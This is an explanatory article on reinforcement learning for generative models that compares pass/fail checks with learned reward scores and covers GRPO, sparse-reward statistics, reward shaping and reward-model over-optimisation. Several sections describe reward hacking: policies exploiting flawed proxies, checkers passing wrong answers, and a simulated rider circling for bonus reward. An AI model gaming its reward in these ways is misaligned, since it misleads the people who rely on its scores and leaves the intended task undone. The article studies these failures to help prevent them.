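# Sparse verifiable rewards versus learned quality scores in reinforcement learning for generative models

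## How rewards train a generative model, and the two kinds compared here

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader returns a number for that output (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. Developers of generative models, which produce text, images, video or sound, usually add this stage after a longer one in which the model learns to imitate many examples. After imitation alone, a language model may write a fluent solution that ends in the wrong number. Similarly, no prompt reliably makes an image model produce a small file, because image captions rarely state file size. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses file size as a test target for that reason.

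Graders fall into two broad families. A verifiable reward is a score from a fixed program that checks a stated condition, such as whether the answer matches, the tests pass, or the picture contains three zebras. A learned quality score comes from a model trained on human ratings or comparisons, or from a general model prompted to act as a judge. A strict check can return zero for every attempt, which leaves nothing to learn from, and it doesn't measure anything outside its condition. A learned score nearly always differs between outputs, but it is an estimate, and training can drive the model towards outputs where the estimate is wrong.

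### Generation as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model fits this description with little adjustment. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the situation as the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action as the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so an algorithm can compute it exactly and raise or lower it.

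Image generators are harder to train with rewards. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over several dozen steps. Nobody can feasibly compute the probability of the finished picture, because a great many noise paths could lead to it. Black and colleagues got round this by treating each denoising step as an action. The situation is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The model draws that next image from a Gaussian distribution whose mean a neural network predicts and whose variance is fixed in advance, so each step has an exact probability. *VGGRPO* (2026), a paper on video generation, explains that the grader can be a black box as a result, because the algorithm needs only the number the grader returns and never has to differentiate through the grader. A count of zebras,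 which jumps from two to three, is therefore as usable as a smooth score.

Most recent image and video generators use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise towards an image. The usual sampler is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so its steps have no probabilities for training to adjust. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds fresh noise at each step, which makes the step a Gaussian draw, and corrects the velocity so that, in theory, the distribution of images at every stage stays the same. It uses 10 steps per image during training and 40 afterwards. The theory holds for very small steps, but Wang and Yu (2025) show in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* that with so few steps the method leaves visible grain in the training images, and models that score aesthetics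 or human preference then often misrank them.

In all these cases the reward normally comes once, for the finished output. Black and colleagues define it as zero at every denoising step except the last.

### The objective and the algorithm

Training seeks the policy π that maximises

J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average of r over prompts x and over outputs y that the policy produces. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from π₀, the model as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's outputs of log π(y given x) − log π₀(y given x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that were unlikely under the original model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Srivastava and Aggarwal explain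 that without the penalty, a language model can slide into gibberish that exploits a flaw in the reward.

Both families of grader use the same objective. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an open language-model training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and describes the method as the existing human-feedback objective with a checking function in place of the reward model. In that paper, a correct answer receives a reward of 10, and β for the final 8-billion-parameter model was 0.05. An answer whose probability has risen tenfold therefore contributes 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12, to the penalty. This is small compared with a reward of 10, so a penalty of this size restrains drift that adds little reward but has hardly any effect on drift that adds a lot.

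Most of the systems in this field optimise the objective with GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces outputs that beat the prediction. GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 in the original work), scores them all, and gives output i the advantage

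Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / sd

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Subtracting the mean turns the reward into a comparison: an output gains probability if it did better than its siblings and loses probability if it did worse, however good or bad the whole group was. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units. A correct answer worth 10 and one worth 1 produce identical advantages.

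For each token or denoising step, the algorithm then computes a ratio ρ, the step's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. It maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ)A, where A is the advantage and clip holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a step with a positive advantage by more than a fifth doesn't increase the objective any further. Clipping limits how much one batch of samples can change the policy. GRPO puts the KL penalty directly into this loss, whereas PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at each token.

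DeepSeekMath scored answers with a learned reward model, though later papers often cite it as an origin of training on verifiable rewards. GRPO works the same way whatever the source of the reward.

### Verifiable rewards

Answer matching is the simplest case. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Tulu 3's checker extracts the final number from the model's text and compares it with the stored answer. The reward is 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Tulu 3 also uses small functions that test whether a response obeys a stated constraint.

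For code, the checker runs unit tests, which execute the model's code on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A checker doesn't always need a stored answer. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) generates puzzles together with the code that grades them. In one puzzle, the model must find the path with the smallest total across a grid of numbers, and the verifier computes that total and compares it with the model's answer. The method uses the fact that some problems, such as Sudoku, are hard to solve but easy to check.

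Object counting can provide a verifiable reward for images. The GenEval benchmark, which includes prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes", runs an object detector on the generated image and applies a rule to the boxes the detector returns.

All of these programs can make mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish false positives, where the program accepts a wrong output, from false negatives, where it rejects a right one. For example, an answer matcher that expects "0.5" and rejects "1/2" produces a false negative.

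### Learned quality scores

People find it easier to say which of two pictures they prefer than to give each a mark out of ten that stays consistent from one day to the next. Many learned scores therefore start from pairs. The standard way to turn pairs into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden quality q and that a person prefers output a to output b with probability

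P(a over b) = σ(q(a) − q(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal qualities give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. A neural network supplies q, and training minimises

loss = −log σ(q(preferred) − q(rejected))

averaged over the collected pairs. The loss is large when the network scores the rejected output higher, and close to zero when it puts the preferred one well ahead.

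The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to the scores of all outputs for a prompt changes nothing. Because the absolute level of such a score is arbitrary, GRPO can subtract the group mean without losing useful information. DeepSeekMath likewise notes that group comparison suits graders trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

PickScore, which Liu and colleagues use for images, was trained on a large set of human comparisons between pictures made from the same prompt. Other graders are trained on ratings. One is the LAION aesthetics predictor, which is among the rewards Black and colleagues use. It is a linear model that takes general-purpose image features as input, and it was trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10.

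### Sparse is not the same as terminal

Terminal rewards and sparse rewards are often both called "sparse". A terminal reward comes once, at the end, with no credit assigned to the earlier steps. A sparse reward is zero for most of the outputs that the policy samples. *RL for Consistency Models* (2024) attributes the difficulty of training diffusion models to "the long horizon and sparse rewards", but the difficulty there is that the score comes only after 50 or more denoising steps, which makes the reward terminal. Whether it is also sparse depends on the score.

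A reward based on file size is terminal, since it attaches to the finished image, and it is about as verifiable as a reward can be. Yet every sample carries information, because nearly every image has a different file size.

A terminal reward does not distinguish the parts of an answer that helped from those that didn't. *FIPO* (2026) describes how GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an answer, whatever each token contributed. In a correct solution, a mistaken step is therefore reinforced as much as the step that corrects it. DeepSeekMath also tried a variant in which a learned model scores each reasoning step, so the reward is not terminal.

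Whether a reward is sparse depends on the grader, the prompt and the policy together. A strict check gives a sparse reward when the policy rarely passes it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image generator that Liu and colleagues start from, already gets about half of GenEval's counting prompts right and about a quarter of those on relative position. The model could still always succeed on some of these prompts and never on others, so rewards can be frequent across the whole set but absent on the prompts where the model needs to learn.

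A verifiable reward can give partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, defines it as a checkable signal with whole-number values from 0 to some maximum K. For prompts that ask for lettering in an image, Liu and colleagues start with a score of 1 and subtract an amount proportional to the number of single-character edits that separate the rendered text from the requested text. Rendering "ZEBRA" as "ZEBBA" is one edit in five letters, so it earns 0.8. *Chart Specification* (2026), on models that write code to reproduce a chart, rewards the degree of structural match rather than only whether the code runs. Cai and colleagues note that many systems nevertheless round rewards to 0 or 1 to reduce gaming of the verifier.

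### Four pictures of zebras

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of three zebras" and a group of four images shows 3, 2, 2 and 5 zebras. A strict check gives a reward of 1 for exactly three zebras and 0 otherwise. A partial-credit rule gives r = max(0, 1 − |N − 3|/3) for N zebras. This is the counting rule that Liu and colleagues use, with a floor at zero added. Their published formula gives −0.33 for seven zebras. The learned scores are invented, on the assumption that the image with the right count is murky and the one with five zebras has a fine sunset.

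| Image | Zebras | Strict reward | Advantage | Partial credit | Advantage | Learned score | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.41 | 5.1 | −1.26 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.67 | 0 | 6.3 | +0.63 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.67 | 0 | 5.5 | −0.63 |
| D | 5 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.33 | −1.41 | 6.7 | +1.26 |

For the strict check the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so image A gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73. (The standard deviation here divides by four. Some software divides by three, which shrinks every advantage by 13% and changes no sign.)

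The strict check pushes B, C and D down equally, although two zebras is closer to the requested number than five. Partial credit pushes down only D, because B and C score exactly the group's average and the update pushes them neither up nor down. The designer may not have intended this.

How much partial credit helps depends on the other images in the group. If D is replaced with another picture of two zebras, the rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0 under the strict check and 1, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 under partial credit. Both sets of rewards give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a gap of 1 and a gap of 0.33. The two rules differ most when no image in the group is correct. With counts of 2, 2, 5 and 5, the strict check gives four zeros and no update. Partial credit gives the two-zebra images an advantage of +1 and the five-zebra images −1, which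 moves the policy towards the closer but still incorrect count of two.

The learned score penalizes the only correct image most. The grader is still working as designed, because it estimates visual appeal. It also ranks B above C, while both counting rules treat them the same, because a count cannot capture differences in quality between images with equal counts.

### Checks with a learned part inside

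The zebra example assumed the counts were correct. In practice, a neural network detects the zebras, and the fixed rule only does arithmetic on the network's output. If the network merges two overlapping zebras into one box, a correct picture fails the check. The lettering reward has the same structure. Wang and Yu class it as verifiable but say it relies on a text-recognition model to read the image.

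So the two families are better thought of as regions on a scale. File size and exact answer matching are at one end because they contain no learned component. Unit tests belong there too, though a person or a model had to choose which cases to test. Object counts and lettering come next, because they apply a fixed rule to the output of a perception network. Another of Black and colleagues' rewards is further along. A vision-language model (a network that takes in images and produces text) writes a short description of the picture, and a second learned model measures how much of the prompt the description covers, so only the procedure is fixed. PickScore and the aesthetics predictor are at the far end, together with general models prompted to judge, because the learned network makes the judgment itself.

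Researchers label rewards more by the rule for scoring an output than by the system that applies it. An object count is called verifiable because its condition is explicit and a person could settle any dispute by looking at the picture, which isn't possible for an aesthetic score of 6.3.

### Reward hacking

A reward nearly always stands in for something else the designer wants. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call this stand-in a proxy, and define reward hacking as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. When this happens during training, the measured reward rises while performance on the intended goal falls.

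Their formal definition concerns pairs of reward functions. Write J₁(π) for the expected reward of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) for its expected true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy improves the proxy reward but worsens the true reward. For example, suppose a robot can clean three rooms of equal value. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, though it has done half the work. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one set of cleaned rooms above another that is worth more, so the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair.

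That escape is unavailable when policies can be random, as generative models are. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. In the zebra example, suppose the true goal is the exact count and the proxy is the partial-credit rule, which never scores a wrong count above a right one. A generator that always draws two zebras earns 0.67 in partial credit. One that draws three zebras 40% of the time and five otherwise earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.6, so the proxy ranks it below the first generator, which is never right.

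The authors call their definition strict, "arguably too strict", and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes an alternative that starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the base policy. By this definition, partial credit for zebras is not hackable, because the policy that maximises it draws three every time. Training could still fail to reach that policy if it settled on drawing two.

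Authors disagree about whether verifiable rewards avoid reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that with no learned reward model there is no flawed model to hack, and that the only remaining failure is an output that passes the check without being correct. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, that failure is reward hacking. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) says that hand-written and learned rewards both tend to be vulnerable. The definition supports this view because it does not depend on how the proxy was built.

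The reward curve alone cannot reveal hacking, because it rises whether or not hacking occurs. Detecting it requires a gold measure, an independent measure of quality not used in training. Human judgment is the obvious choice, but it is slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues instead track four automatic measures of image quality and preference while training on counts and lettering. These are also learned scores, so they are reliable only to the extent that they agree with human judgment.

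## What theory says about rare rewards

In the zebra example, the strict check produced no update when the four images showed 2, 2, 5 and 5 zebras, because every reward was zero. How often this happens depends on the probability p that a single output passes the check and the number G of outputs in the group.

### When every output gets the same score

Suppose the outputs are independent draws from the policy. All of them pass with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

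P(uniform group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

When every output in a group receives the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so GRPO gives every output an advantage of zero. Generating the group takes as much compute as generating any other, but only the KL penalty contributes to the policy update.

| Pass probability p | Uniform groups, G = 8 | Uniform groups, G = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 93.8% |
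| 0.01 | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | about 0 |

If each sample has a probability p = 0.01 of passing, about 92% of groups of eight contain no passing sample and so give no learning signal. Groups of 64, the size used in DeepSeekMath, reduce that to 53% but require eight times as many samples. At p = 0.001, a group needs 693 samples for an even chance of at least one pass.

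The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the policy passes 99% of the time wastes as many groups as one that it passes 1% of the time. Successful training therefore also creates uniform groups. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement learning system for language models, reports that the number of prompts with only correct answers keeps growing during training.

When prompts vary in difficulty, putting a model's average accuracy into the formula underestimates the share of uniform groups. If a model always solves half its prompts and never solves the rest, every group is uniform, but the formula predicts only 0.8% at G = 8 from the average accuracy of 50%. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a spread of difficulty can only raise the share above the formula's value at the average. In one of the paper's training runs on GSM8K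 with G = 4, 69% of 800 logged groups were uniform, most of them all wrong. The formula gives 32% at the untrained model's average accuracy of about 25%.

Bay and Yearick (2026) give a larger estimate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They applied the formula to the success rates of an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 215,608 mathematics problems, each attempted 64 times. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal at G = 8, and 17% would give none at G = 64. They call 11.2% of the problems irreducible because the model solved them either never or always. "Irreducible" is too strong, since a problem with p = 0.01 fails all 64 attempts more than half the time.

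*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and finds a correlation of −0.86 between model performance and the share of problems for which every sampled answer is wrong. This fits the theory, but a weaker model will also have more of these problems, so the correlation doesn't show which one causes the other.

For groups that do contain both outcomes, Bay and Yearick derive the size of the update exactly, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty. If k of the G outputs pass, the update is

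(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (s₊ − s₋)

where s₊ is the average direction in which the model's parameters must move to make the correct outputs more likely, and s₋ is the same for the wrong ones. The first factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With G = 8 it is 0.5 when half the outputs pass and 0.33 when only one does, so a single success still produces two-thirds of the maximum. That success also carries most of the weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a correct output as the square root of the number wrong over the number right. For one success in eight this is 2.65, while each failure gets −0.38. Rare successes therefore have a large effect when they come, including any that the checker has passed by mistake.

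### Partial credit on a 20-step task

If a task has 20 steps and the policy gets each one right with probability 0.8, it produces a completely correct solution with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. When only such solutions are rewarded and attempts are sampled in groups of G = 8, all the attempts receive the same reward in about 91% of groups. With 40 such steps, only about one attempt in 7,500 succeeds. *VAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance's Seed team on training reasoning models, also notes that long chains of reasoning reduce how often a checker returns a nonzero reward.

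If the reward is instead the share of steps completed before the first error, the average reward is about 0.20, because the expected number of such steps is 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8²⁰ = 3.95 out of 20. More important for GRPO, eight attempts now receive the same reward only if they all fail at the same step or all succeed, which happens about three times in a million.

Early updates mostly affect the early steps, because only 11% of attempts get through the first ten without an error. As the policy improves on these steps, more attempts reach the later ones. A video model that must trace a path through a maze faces this kind of task. The method requires a checker that can evaluate individual steps, so a stored final answer isn't enough.

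### Remedies that keep the check

Partial credit changes what the policy is rewarded for. Several other methods keep the check unchanged and are designed to make a mixed group more likely.

Supervised training on worked examples before reinforcement learning raises p directly. In the 20-step task, where every step must succeed, raising per-step accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the success rate from 1.2% to 12% and reduces the share of uniform groups at G = 8 from 91% to 35%.

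Developers can also train on easier problems first. *DRIFT* (2026) classes a problem as medium difficulty if at least 80% of its groups would be mixed. For groups of eight, that means a pass rate between about 18% and 82%. Developers can return to problems outside this range once the policy has improved. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead makes hard problems easier by starting the model partway through a reference solution. If the reference supplies the first 15 of the 20 steps, the policy has to get only five right. It does so 33% of the time, and the share of uniform groups drops to 4%. This method needs full reference solutions, even though the check may need only an answer.

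Larger groups help most when the extra samples go to hard prompts. Bay and Yearick compare the average update from a group of a given size with the update from a very large group. Reaching 95% of the large-group value takes 11 samples for a prompt that the policy passes half the time and 69 for one that it passes 5% of the time. Using the same group size for every prompt therefore gives too many samples to prompts of medium difficulty and too few to hard ones. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives harder prompts more samples for this reason. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops at the first correct answer. If none appears, it substitutes a correct answer that the model gave to the same prompt earlier in training, if one exists.

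Another common remedy is to drop the uniform groups. *DAPO* samples more prompts than it needs, discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. Every prompt in the batch then contributes to the update. The system reached the same performance in fewer update steps, but the method doesn't reduce the amount of generation. At p = 0.01 and G = 8, getting one mixed group from a prompt takes about 13 attempts, or roughly 100 samples. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, dropping uniform groups gave the fastest learning on the hardest quarter of problems but required 3.5 times as many samples. Their simulated policy had one adjustable number per problem, so learning on one problem couldn't help with another, whereas in a language model it might.

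Dropping also doesn't give hard prompts a signal. *Reinforce-Ada* notes that with a fixed group size, the hardest prompts are the most likely to be discarded, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects that on hard prompts, dropping amplifies the average advantage of wrong answers more than that of right ones. For p = 0.01 and G = 8, the factors are about 15 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. This imbalance is less serious than it sounds, because nearly all the wrong answers were in all-wrong groups, where their advantage was zero, and removing zeros increases the magnitude of an average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the positive and negative advantages still cancel within each remaining group.

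There is also some experimental evidence against dropping. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with G = 8, dropping made training use more computing resources and hindered further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75. It suggests that dropping may remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only inferior ones to compare. That explanation doesn't fit *DAPO*'s rule, which discards whole groups, so the result still needs to be explained.

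Nie and colleagues keep the uniform groups and stop comparing answers with the group average. In their version a correct answer always has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1, so an all-wrong group pushes down every answer in it. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on GSM8K for 200 steps:

| Method | Accuracy, G = 4 | Accuracy, G = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group average | 28.4% | 81.7% |
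| Fixed +1 and −1 | 73.8% | 85.8% |

As the uniform-group formula predicts, the group average did badly with small groups and recovered with larger ones. But the sizes of the differences are hard to interpret. The untrained model scored 25.5% here but 81.4% in a second evaluation, which used 200 sampled questions and different generation settings. A gap that large suggests the low scores came partly from answers that were cut short or laid out in a form the checker didn't accept, and training may have mostly repaired that. The runs with G = 8 also used a shorter limit on answer length. On a harder set of problems, the fixed rule did slightly worse than the group average at G = 8 (29.3% against 32.3%).

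A learned quality score can also separate the outputs in a uniform group, but the update then depends on that score's errors.

### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers have long added intermediate rewards to help a policy find a distant goal, a practice known as reward shaping. But the policy can learn to collect these rewards instead of reaching the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives the example of a bicycle that earns 100 points at its goal and loses 1 for every move. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, riding in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly earns more than arriving. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which such a bonus led the simulated rider to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

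The solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from s to s′ add the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards and equals 1 if they count in full. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. If γ = 1, the potential of the end state must be zero. The bicycle now gains 3 points when it moves towards the goal and loses 3 when it moves back, so a circle earns nothing.

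Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that if an added reward doesn't have this form, there are tasks in which it makes a worse policy optimal. Such a reward may be harmless on a particular task, but the designer has to show that from the details of the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the converse to cases where the designer already knows certain things about how actions change the state.

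For a generative model with γ = 1, summing the shaping term F over all the steps of one output leaves only Φ(end) − Φ(start), because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The end potential is zero, so shaping adds −Φ(start) in total, which is the same for every output that begins from the same prompt. Potential-based shaping therefore leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, and in the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the shaped and original rewards are unhackable.

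Ordinary partial credit lacks this guarantee because the policy keeps the credit when an attempt fails. In the 20-step task, let Φ be the share of steps completed before the first error. An attempt that fails after four correct steps collects 0.2 along the way. Potential-based shaping takes the 0.2 back at the end, while ordinary partial credit does not. This can change which of two policies scores higher. Suppose one policy always completes 12 steps and then fails, while another solves the whole task half the time and otherwise fails at once. Partial credit gives the first 0.6 and the second 0.5, although the first never solves the task. A policy that always succeeds would beat both, but the danger is that training settles on the first kind of policy and never finds one that always succeeds.

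Potential-based shaping has no effect in GRPO if the algorithm adds up the rewards for an output and gives every step the same advantage. Shaping adds the same constant to each output's total, and subtracting the group mean removes it, so the outputs in an all-wrong group still have equal rewards. Ordinary partial credit can separate those outputs only because it changes their totals by different amounts, which the theorem rules out.

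Shaping can help when the algorithm assigns credit to steps separately. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best policy's expected future reward from each state. PPO's second network estimates something similar for the current policy, and *VAPO* argues that such a network allows more precise credit than GRPO's single advantage. *VAPO* scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, more than ten points above *DAPO* with the same starting model and a right-or-wrong checker. It also made several other changes, including an extra imitation loss on the rare correct answers, so the gain can't all be attributed to the second network.

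*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026), by Tong, Liu and colleagues, uses step rewards for image generation that have the same form as a potential difference. By "sparse" they mean a reward given only at the end. They take the noisy images from before and after a denoising step, finish both without further randomness, and reward the step with the difference between the two final scores. They find that these estimated scores often rise and fall several times during generation, so a single final reward reinforces some steps that made the image worse. The differences again add up to the final score minus a starting value. However, the method compares each step's reward separately across the group and adds a larger reward at certain turning points, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

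### Accurate rewards that barely vary

Learned scores are much less likely than verifiable rewards to produce exact ties, but they can still give a policy very little to learn from, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs that it ranks correctly, which ignores how far apart the scores are. The paper measures this spread with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the current policy's outputs for a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such outputs.

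The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the initial reward variance, averaged over prompts, to the power −1/3. A thousandfold reduction in variance therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the one used in training. It holds because the gradient is close to zero when the scores of likely outputs barely differ, and it can't grow quickly from there.

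The reward from a strict pass/fail check has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an output passes. This variance is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01. Even if the check is perfectly accurate, the model may still learn slowly because passing outputs hardly ever occur.

Razin and colleagues tested the result by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong reward model stood in for human judgment. They trained five weaker reward models to imitate the strong one, and also made a version of the strong one that kept its rankings but moved its scores closer together.

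| Grader | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-separating imitation | 0.630 | 66% |
| Least-separating imitation | 0.314 | 59% |
| Stand-in for human judgment | 0.256 | 100% |
| Squeezed version | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version improved the policy more slowly than less accurate graders did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imitations raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the graders, the correlation with the gain in true reward after one pass was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs. These figures come from only a handful of graders, one of which was built to be accurate and slow to improve the policy.

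High variance isn't enough either. With longer training on an imitation of the true reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall through reward hacking. In a second experiment, training on the public reward model with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise as much.

The main experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each output's score with the average of the others, without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which scales small score gaps up to the size of large ones, as in the zebra example. Closely spaced scores should therefore matter less for GRPO than these experiments imply, although the division also magnifies noise. Division doesn't help when every output in a group has the same score, because the gap is zero.

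### What the starting model can already produce

Reward variance depends on both the grader and the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can train some starting policies better than another reward model does and train others much worse, even when all the policies begin with the same true reward. The grader has to distinguish between outputs that the policy being trained actually produces.

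They also give an upper limit on training time under a helpful reward, in a simplified setting where the policy has one adjustable number per output and the gradient is exact. The limit is proportional to 1/π₀(y), where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of producing a suitably good output y. If that probability falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the limit grows a hundredfold. This holds for both learned scores and checks. A learned score can give the better of two poor outputs a higher value and so lead the policy towards good ones, but it can't reinforce an output that the policy never samples.

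At p = 0, the uniform-group formula gives 100% for every group size. *Max Out GRPO Signal* calls the problems at or near this point the dead zone. In its tests, a model trained with ordinary GRPO found a correct answer within 16 attempts for only about 35% of a set of hard problems. Nie and colleagues' fixed rule doesn't solve the dead-zone problem either. Their weakest model, with 2 billion parameters, scored 17.4% both before and after training.

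Training on a check may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may only make the model find known solutions more often. Nie and colleagues' fixed rule raised accuracy on a single attempt from 81.4% to 93.2%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 97.2% to 99.4%. They conclude that training mainly made existing solutions easier to find. However, the second measure could have risen by only 2.8 points, so a problem set that the starting model mostly fails in 100 attempts would be a much better test.

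## What theory says about rewards that contain errors

A reward can vary enough to teach a policy and still be wrong about particular outputs. How far an ideal learner would exploit such an error depends on the objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL penalty. For a given prompt, its best policy has an exact formula:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting policy and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula holds because the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*), which is largest when the policy π matches π\*. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives the same exponential form for a single penalised update.

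### Errors at the penalised optimum

A pass/fail check multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor. Suppose that 30% of a policy's outputs are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the check, and the remaining 60% fail. With a weak penalty, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on outputs that pass, so 75% are correct and 25% are accepted errors. Both groups grow by a factor of 2.5, so the ratio between them stays at three to one. Tulu 3's settings, a reward of 10 and a β of 0.05, are close to this limit because they multiply the odds of an accepted output against a rejected one by e²⁰⁰.

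Among accepted outputs, the ratio of errors to correct outputs stays the same for each prompt, but it can change across a set of prompts. Suppose the policy solves an easy prompt 90% of the time with no accepted errors. On a hard prompt it never succeeds, but 1% of its outputs pass the check anyway. Errors initially make up about 1% of all accepted outputs. At the optimum, outputs for both prompts pass almost every time, and errors make up half of all accepted outputs.

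Under a learned score, the factor depends on the size of the score, so the largest overestimates gain most. For example, suppose a flawed output has a starting probability of 0.001 and a score of 3, and a good output has the remaining probability and a score of 1. The optimum multiplies the odds of the flawed output by exp(2/β). At β = 0.5 the factor is 55, and the flawed output ends up with a probability of about 5%. At β = 0.25 the factor is 2,981, and the flawed output is about three times as likely as the good one. The two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.29, so a modest change in the penalty can make a rare error dominant.

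### Over-optimising a learned score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this plays out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed reward model in place of human judgment and trained other reward models on its labels. As they optimised a policy against one of these imitations, the imitation's score kept rising, while the score from the stand-in for human judgment rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the following curve fitted the gain in the stand-in's score under reinforcement learning:

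gain = d(a − c log d)

The constants a and c depend on the reward model. This gain peaks at d = exp(a/c − 1) and falls to zero when d is e times larger, or about 7.4 times the KL. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the curve was d(a − cd). These formulas describe the measurements and don't come from a proof. In these experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the stand-in's score at a given distance, and its effect resembled stopping earlier.

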